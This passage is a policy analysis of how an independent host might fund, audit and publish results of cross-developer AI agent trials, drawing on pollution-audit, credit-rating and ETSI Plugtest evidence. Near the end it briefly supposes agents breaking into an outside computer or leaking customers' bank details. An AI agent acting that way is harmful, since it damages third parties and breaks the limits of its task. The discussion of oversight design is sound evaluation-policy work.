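- **Central payment.** The auditor's money came from a common pool, so the plant couldn't hold it back.
- **A fixed fee.** Each audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

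In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the same colleges re-checked some plants in the old system without telling the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

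| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

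About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

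Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts and the re-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The pool held money raised for the study, and nobody has shown that auditors would be equally honest if the plants had paid into it.

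### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower, or "issuer", usually pays for the rating. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match.

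Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies, both of credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, bundles of debt that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. The team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades.

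None of these studies assigned payment at random, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But their results are consistent with it, and they cover large firms with reputations to protect, in a rich country.

### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

Gujarat's old safeguards of certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence didn't stop auditors from misreporting while the plants still chose and paid them. A host that cited its accreditation as proof of honesty would be relying on the same kind of safeguard.

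Re-checks would transfer to agent testing with some changes. An agent's results vary from run to run, much as a plant's pollution varies from day to day. If a second team repeated 40 of the 200 runs for B and C, and the true success rate were 31%, the standard error of its result would be about seven points. The re-check would probably expose a host that reported 60%, but not one that reported 40%. Scoring the original transcripts again would be more precise, because chance differences between runs wouldn't matter, but more people would read secret messages.

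A host would also face different pressure than in Gujarat, where a false report helped the plant that paid for it. A generous score for B's agent paired with C's would help both developers and hurt A and D, who might want to complain. But A and D will never see that score if the host protects everyone's secrets by showing each developer only its own pairings.

The credit rating evidence suggests that relying on a few customers is risky. A host funded equally by four developers would lose a quarter of its income if one left. But bond issuers need good ratings to borrow at low interest rates, while a private score with no certificate doesn't help a developer sell its agent. Vendor payment is therefore probably least dangerous in the first private rounds, and the danger would grow if buyers started asking for the scores before choosing an agent.

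Plants in Gujarat were also legally required to be audited, although around 30% submitted no report in a given year, whereas an AI developer can decline to take part. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unflattering report worries, "Is my business going to dry up?" Central payment protects a host's fee for the current round, but the host still needs developers to submit agents for the next one.

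### Who pays AI evaluators now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and found that developers had carried out 68% of them themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones worked for several developers. In some cases, the developers they assessed had funded them. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose.

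METR is the clearest example of refusing developers' money. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But METR has other ties to developers. In a disclosure carried by NPR, it said that it shares an office building with some AI developers' staff and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Refusing fees doesn't remove these ties, and a small field would struggle to find experts without any.

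Anthropic directly pays one of its outside evaluators, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty staff are to test Anthropic's safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". A separate Accenture unit, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, promotes Claude to companies.

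That arrangement appears to break a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under the letter, a developer should not own or govern its embedded evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant business with the developer or accept any payment that depends on its findings. A host could charge entry fees and still meet all of these conditions. But a developer could still choose a more lenient host next time, which is the pressure the rating studies point to.

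Philanthropic funding has its critics too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the movement of money and staff among AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust the same structure if the companies sold oil or tobacco. The map shows these connections, but he doesn't identify any evaluation finding that a donor changed. He also says the map is incomplete and was made with extensive help from AI. Still, a donor whose fortune is in one developer's shares has a financial interest in how that developer's agent scores.

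### Licensed verifiers

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license "independent verification organizations" to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws based on this idea in September 2026. One sets up the framework and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would also provide for these organizations, but it is still a bill.

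Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would help if the state checked verifiers' work and withdrew licences from careless ones. But Gujarat's auditors were also licensed, and if developers can choose among several licensed verifiers and negotiate the fee, the system will look much like the one that failed there. The rules would also need to settle who assigns the verifier and who re-checks its work.

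A licence could still help a trial host by making its qualifications easier to establish, and by giving the state a reason to object if developers hired someone unqualified. Neither kind of law would guarantee that rivals test their agents together, because a verifier can check each company separately.

### What the four-developer trial would cost

Under the earlier guesses, the agents write 440 million tokens across the 2,000 two-agent runs, including private reasoning. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read. At those prices, the written tokens would cost $11,000. Prices vary widely between models, and nobody has set one for an unreleased agent.

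Reading costs more because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each agent takes 100 steps per run and reads an average of 70,000 tokens per step, the total is 28 billion tokens, or $140,000. Developers often charge about a tenth of the normal price for text a model has just processed, which would cut this to about $14,000. One pass through the trial would then cost roughly $25,000, or $12.50 a run. The host should budget for three passes, since developers will change their agents during the week and every agent needs a final test after the freeze.

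The other figures in this table are also guesses. The staff are the 15 people described earlier, who work for eight weeks to prepare the round, run it and read the transcripts.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Three passes of 2,000 runs | $75,000 |
| Host's staff | 15 people for eight weeks at $5,000 a week each | $600,000 |
| Writing tasks | 20 tasks at $3,000 each | $60,000 |
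| Testing the isolation | Two outside specialists for four weeks at $10,000 a week each | $80,000 |
| Relay, storage and access controls | Lump sum | $25,000 |
| Lawyers | 150 hours at $600 | $90,000 |
| Security audit and insurance | Lump sum | $100,000 |
| Re-checks | 400 repeated runs, and two outside scorers for two weeks at $5,000 a week each | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,055,000** |

This total is about twice the $500,000 used in earlier examples. Staff account for 57% of it and tokens for 7%. The total would be about $1.4 million without the discount on repeated reading, or with token prices five times higher. Later rounds should cost less because the host could reuse the contracts and the relay.

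The host could save money by employing fewer people to read transcripts, but that would be risky. Mother Jones reported that the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and that they acknowledged the agents' judgment was significantly worse than human researchers'.

METR has disclosed a conflict of interest over free computing, which companies were already giving it in its early years, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The budget also suggests that a host could easily avoid this conflict in a trial, because paying the list price for every token would add only 7% to its costs.

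### Four ways to pay

| Source | Who picks the host? | Who can withdraw the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fees | The entrants, unless they give up the choice | Any entrant, by not entering again |
| Pooled levy | The fund's board | Members at renewal, if the levy is voluntary; lawmakers, if it is compulsory |
| Public money | An agency or ministry | The legislature or the government |
| Philanthropy | The donor, or a board it appoints | The donor, when the grant ends or its conditions allow |

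**Entry fees** are the quickest to arrange. An equal split would be about $264,000 per developer, which is trivial for the largest companies but not for a start-up. If one developer withdrew before paying, the others would each owe about $352,000, so the host might be tempted to favor a developer that was thinking of leaving. The developers should therefore pay in advance, with no refund for leaving. The fee must not depend on the scores, and paying more should not buy extra influence.

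**A pooled levy** separates payment from entry. Suppose eight developers agree to fund three rounds a year, at about $3.2 million in total. Each would pay roughly $396,000 a year whether or not it entered an agent, so a developer that disliked a result couldn't save money by skipping the next round. But if those developers appointed the fund's board, they could still choose a lenient host, as members of a consortium could.

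US public companies must help pay for inspections of their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of corporate scandals, imposed this levy and created a nonprofit body to do the inspections. Companies can't withhold the money if they dislike an inspection, but they still hire and pay their own auditors, so the levy leaves the original conflict of interest in place. A similar levy on AI developers would need a new law, and a first trial can't wait for one.

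Public funding would free the host from relying on entrants' fees. One round would cost about $1.1 million, more than a tenth of CAISI's 2026 funding, so a government would probably have to increase its institute's budget. Ministers and legislators would have to explain to taxpayers why their money was being used to improve the products of some of the world's richest companies. They could fairly answer that the public is also harmed when agents fail together, but that case is easier to make if the public can see some of the results.

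Philanthropy could fund a first round sooner than any other source independent of the entrants. The whole budget is about 1.5% of the new funding commitments to METR, though those donors may have given the money for other work. A three-year grant paid in advance would leave the donor little power over any one result. The host should publish its donors' names and their holdings in AI companies, and could apply the FCC's thresholds in reverse by refusing money from anyone who owns 10% or more of an entrant. That wouldn't catch a donor who owns a small percentage of a very valuable company, so a limit on the share of a donor's wealth invested in entrants would also be useful.

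The funding sources can also be combined to copy most of the Gujarat reform without a new law. Each developer would pay its fee into an account controlled by a trustee who works for none of them, and a charity would cover the start-ups' fees. The trustee would choose the host at random from two or three qualified laboratories, pay it a fixed sum and hire a separate team to do the re-checks. If only one laboratory is qualified, the trustee could at least assign the host's scorers to pairings at random. Developers could reject a laboratory on stated security grounds, but only before the selection.

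This leaves the developers free to refuse the next round. They could promise at the outset to enter three rounds and forfeit a deposit if they don't. A large developer that wanted to hide an agent would hardly notice losing a $264,000 deposit, so it would probably care more about the other entrants knowing it had withdrawn than about the money.

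## What can be published, and do anonymous results stay anonymous?

The host also has to decide what outsiders may learn from a trial. ETSI, which runs the Plugtests, regularly publishes reports on tests between rivals without revealing whose products failed.

### One report, table by table

In September 2024 ETSI held a four-day Plugtest in Málaga, Spain, for equipment that lets cars exchange radio messages with each other, with pedestrians and with roadside units. ETSI (2024) published its report 12 days after the event. The report names the companies that brought equipment, including seven makers of in-car units and two providers of the security certificates that vehicles use to recognise genuine messages. But only the companies in a session could see its detailed results, and every published figure combines the results of all the pairs tested.

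This table combines ETSI's results by type of test with its results for each single test.

| Type of test | Tests listed | Tests nobody completed | Runs passed | Runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles sharing what their sensors detect | 9 | 5 | 87 | 10 |
| Protecting pedestrians and cyclists | 18 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Security certificates | 25 | 2 | 58 | 1 |
| Conformance to the standards | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
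| Outdoor tests | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Laboratory tests of basic messaging | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **70** | **30** | **164** | **11** |

(ETSI's breakdown by type also has a column of total runs, but it doesn't match the passes and failures beside it, so this table leaves it out.)

ETSI reports an overall success rate of 93.7%, or 164 of 175 runs. Those runs cover only 40 of the 70 listed tests, and 17 of those 40 have a single result. Seven of the 11 failures came from one test of how vehicles handle messages about objects that other vehicles have detected. Readers can therefore see where the technology is weak, but they can't tell which companies' products failed.

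The report ends with a list of problems in the standards and test plans. For example, one test used sensor angles of −30 and −20, although the standard's data format doesn't allow negative values. Every vendor can use a note like that, and it doesn't expose any vendor's product. A host could report the "deadline" misunderstanding in the same way, without naming the agents.

Anonymous results can sometimes be traced to a vendor when there are few of them. One of the certificate tests had two results, a pass and a failure. ETSI doesn't disclose who took part in those runs, but if each of the two certificate providers took part in one, the provider that passed knows that its competitor failed. ETSI also showed all participants running totals during the event, along with a daily schedule of sessions. A vendor that noted the totals before and after a session could sometimes have worked out how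 it went, although several sessions ran at once. To prevent this, a host should release its totals only after the last run.

### Why the pass rates are high

Similar rates have been published for other Plugtests. The sixth event on mission-critical services (push-to-talk, data and video for users such as emergency crews) had a success rate of 97.6% across more than 1,300 tests, according to the SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry body. ETSI lists that event as taking place in November 2021. In July 2025, ETSI announced a rate of 88% for the first event on NGSI-LD, the data-exchange standard.

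ETSI gave two reasons for its high rates. The first is that vendors prepare thoroughly. Before Málaga, for example, they and the organisers held weekly calls. The second is that the rate reflects the areas where most products support the features. When a product lacks a feature, the teams record "not applicable", which doesn't count as a failure. Companies with very unfinished products may also not attend.

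The second reason would matter a great deal in an agent trial. In the invented results, B and C succeed in 62 of their 200 runs, or 31%. Suppose five of the 20 tasks need a payment tool that C's agent can't use, so all 50 runs on those tasks fail. If the host marks them "not applicable", the rate rises to 62 out of 150, or 41%. Both figures are correct, but a customer who wants the agents to make payments needs the lower one. The host should therefore publish how many runs it planned, how many it completed and how many it left out because an agent lacked a feature.

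### Working out the missing score

Suppose only A, B and C enter, and the host publishes just an anonymous total of 402 successes in 600 cross-play runs, or 67%. Developer A knows that its agent had 172 successes with B and 168 with C. It subtracts these 340 from 402 and gets 62, the number of successes in the runs that paired B with C. B and C can each work out their rivals' result in the same way.

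With four entrants, the total is 922 successes in 1,200 runs, or 76.8%. A can subtract its own three results, which leaves 406 successes across three pairs (BC, BD and CD), an average of 68%. A learns that something went badly wrong among its rivals but can't tell which pair was responsible. If A and D pool their results, though, they know that five of the six pairs account for 860 successes, which leaves 62 for B and C.

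In general, all but two of the entrants have to pool their results to work out the last pair's score exactly. Including self-play scores in the total gives only limited protection. A and D would then have three unknown scores, but they could estimate the score for B and C by assuming that each does about as well with its own copy as A and D do with theirs. With the invented scores, this gives 31%, which happens to be exactly right.

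The trial agreement can forbid entrants to share results with each other, and competition law gives them another reason not to. However, no contract can stop a developer from privately subtracting its own results from a published total. With three entrants, this would reveal the result for the other two as a pair, so the trial should publish no total. With four, a single rival cannot work out a pair's result this way, but two rivals could by pooling their results, and only the contract protects the pair against that.

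### What the defences cost the reader

Rounding the total makes the subtraction less exact. Here is what A and D could work out together from different versions of the four-developer result, and what the public would learn.

| The host publishes | A and D can infer that B and C succeeded in | The public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 76.8% | About 31% of runs | The average |
| 77% | 29% to 35% | The average |
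| About 80% (to the nearest ten) | 20% to 80% | A rough average |
| Five of the six pairs scored above 80% | 80% or less | Most pairs work well and one doesn't |

Rounding to the nearest ten hides the B–C failure well, but readers can't tell whether one pair failed or all six were mediocre. An exact average has the same problem, since six pairs that each scored 77% would produce almost the same figure. The last row is the most useful to the public, but it also lets A and D identify the lowest-scoring pair.

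Adding more developers would better protect each pair's result. With ten developers there are 45 pairs, and eight developers would have to pool their results to work out the score of the pair formed by the other two. But if 44 pairs scored 86% and the pair of B and C scored 31%, the average would be 84.8%, and hardly anyone would notice the failure.

A minimum group size is simpler. The host could refuse to publish any total from fewer than five entrants, the minimum in the old American safe harbour for health-care surveys. A developer would then need at least three others to share their results before it could work out a rival's. But the first trial, with four developers, could not publish a success rate. The rule also has to apply to every line of a table. If ten developers enter but only three agents can make payments, a separate score for payments lets each of those three developers work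 out the other two's combined result.

Delaying publication doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the answer less useful to both rivals and customers, because B may have fixed its agent in the meantime.

The host's staff can also give away results without quoting a number. METR tells its employees not to remark casually that no developer has anything close to a certain ability, because the remark may reveal what the unreleased models they have tested can't do. It also warns them about betting on public prediction markets with inside knowledge. A host that has seen four unreleased agents would need both rules.

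### Recognising an agent by its habits

Anonymous transcripts are harder to protect than anonymous scores. In the cat-and-dog game, anyone who knew which light signal Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each preferred could guess which was which in an unlabelled transcript. Longer conversations contain many more clues, such as recurring phrases, list layouts and date formats. How reliably people could identify unreleased agents this way is unknown, but a developer's next agent will probably keep some of its predecessor's habits.

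The clues also become easier to use once B's agent is on sale, because anyone can then give it a similar task and compare its messages with the published ones. Rewording the transcripts could hide the clues but might also hide the cause of the failure. A short description of each type of failure, like ETSI's notes on the standards, is safer and probably more useful to most readers.

### Redaction instead of anonymity

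Under the agreements that AI developers made with evaluators in late 2026, the report names the developer, but the developer can have certain details removed. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

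Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself (UA.News). METR (2025) had already read both the full and redacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the redactions in its published review.

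OpenAI has more power over Apollo's reports. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove any confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It can also describe the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". By early December, Apollo was using this right to say publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach firm answers, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

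For a trial, a short, closed list of what developers can remove, like Anthropic's, is better than a general right to remove confidential information, because nearly everything in a test of unreleased agents is confidential. Each developer should be able to remove only its own secrets, such as its system instructions, and neither should be able to remove the score. Otherwise, developer B could delete the passage that developer C needs to show that the failure wasn't all C's fault.

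Readers can do more with a redacted report than with an anonymous one. If a retailer reads that B's and C's agents fail together in 69% of runs, it can avoid using them together, even if the host has blacked out the reason. If it reads only that one pair in six fails, it can't tell whether its own agents are affected. Redaction protects methods and designs, but it doesn't help a developer whose main secret is that its agent exists or performs badly.

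### Who needs the names?

Developers will take part more readily if a bad result can't embarrass them. ETSI's events suggest that companies accept being named as participants in a report if their failures stay anonymous. But customers need to know whose agents failed, and so does a regulator investigating why orders between two companies keep going wrong. A fifth developer, E, would also like to know which agents to test its own against.

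Results stay anonymous only if no developer may claim to have passed. If a customer asks A whether its agent was in the failing pair, A will say no, and so will D, which reveals that the pair was B and C. The host would therefore need a ban like OPNFV's on advertising results. That ban would also stop A from truthfully telling its customers that its agent passed.

### A timetable for disclosure

The host could give both sides much of what they want by publishing different facts at different times. Suppose testing runs from 1 to 5 March, B releases its agent on 1 June and C releases its on 1 October.

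| When | What the host discloses | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Scores for a developer's own pairings, with ten failed transcripts from each | That developer |
| By 4 April | Runs planned, completed and left out; the overall rate to the nearest ten; types of failure | The public |
| 28 August, 180 days after testing began | B's score with an unnamed, unreleased agent | The public |
| 1 October, when both agents are on sale | The B–C score, with both names and version numbers | The public |
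| At any time | A serious danger | The authority named in the contract |

The private results help the developers most. After March, B and C will have those results, and both would prefer to avoid the later disclosures. The agreement they sign before testing should therefore make each later disclosure automatic, with no further consent needed.

The anonymous total in April casts suspicion on all four developers. Customers who read "about 80%" may blame A or D, even though both developers' agents did well in every pairing. The figure is also a poor guide to AI agents in general, because the developers volunteered and chose which agents to bring. A cautious host might leave the rate out of its first report and publish only the types of failure, which would help other developers more.

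Waiting to name a pair until both agents are on sale does customers little harm, since they can't use B's agent with C's before then. The August disclosure prevents C from hiding the result by repeatedly postponing its launch. B's customers also learn from it that their agent may fail with others that behave like C's. A and D will probably guess C's identity, and C could object to the disclosure on those grounds.

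By October, B may have changed its agent so much that the March score is unfair. The host can solve this by repeating the 200 runs with the released versions, and it should publish both scores with their dates. The repeat would take about two hours and cost $2,500, at the earlier estimate of $12.50 a run. An outsider could run a similar test for about the same price, so the B–C failure would be hard to hide after October even if the host published nothing.

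A more serious objection is that named results might keep developers away, or lead them to enter only agents that are nearly finished, when faults are harder to fix. No one has tried publishing them, so no one knows how many developers would stay away. In the first round, the host could publish only the scores from after repairs, then add the scores from before repairs in later rounds if enough developers keep taking part.

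Whether the host should report a problem immediately depends on what counts as serious. If an agent breaks into an outside computer, the host should report it within the 24 hours suggested earlier. The case where B's agent gives away a customer's bank details in 12 of 200 runs is less clear, because the agent has no customers yet. The host could tell B at once, give it until the launch to fix the fault, and name B in a public warning if it releases the agent unchanged.

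B may argue that a mistaken report could delay its launch and benefit its rivals. That is a good reason to have a second expert, independent of the entrants, check the evidence the same day. But letting B block the report could force the host to stay silent about the most dangerous faults.
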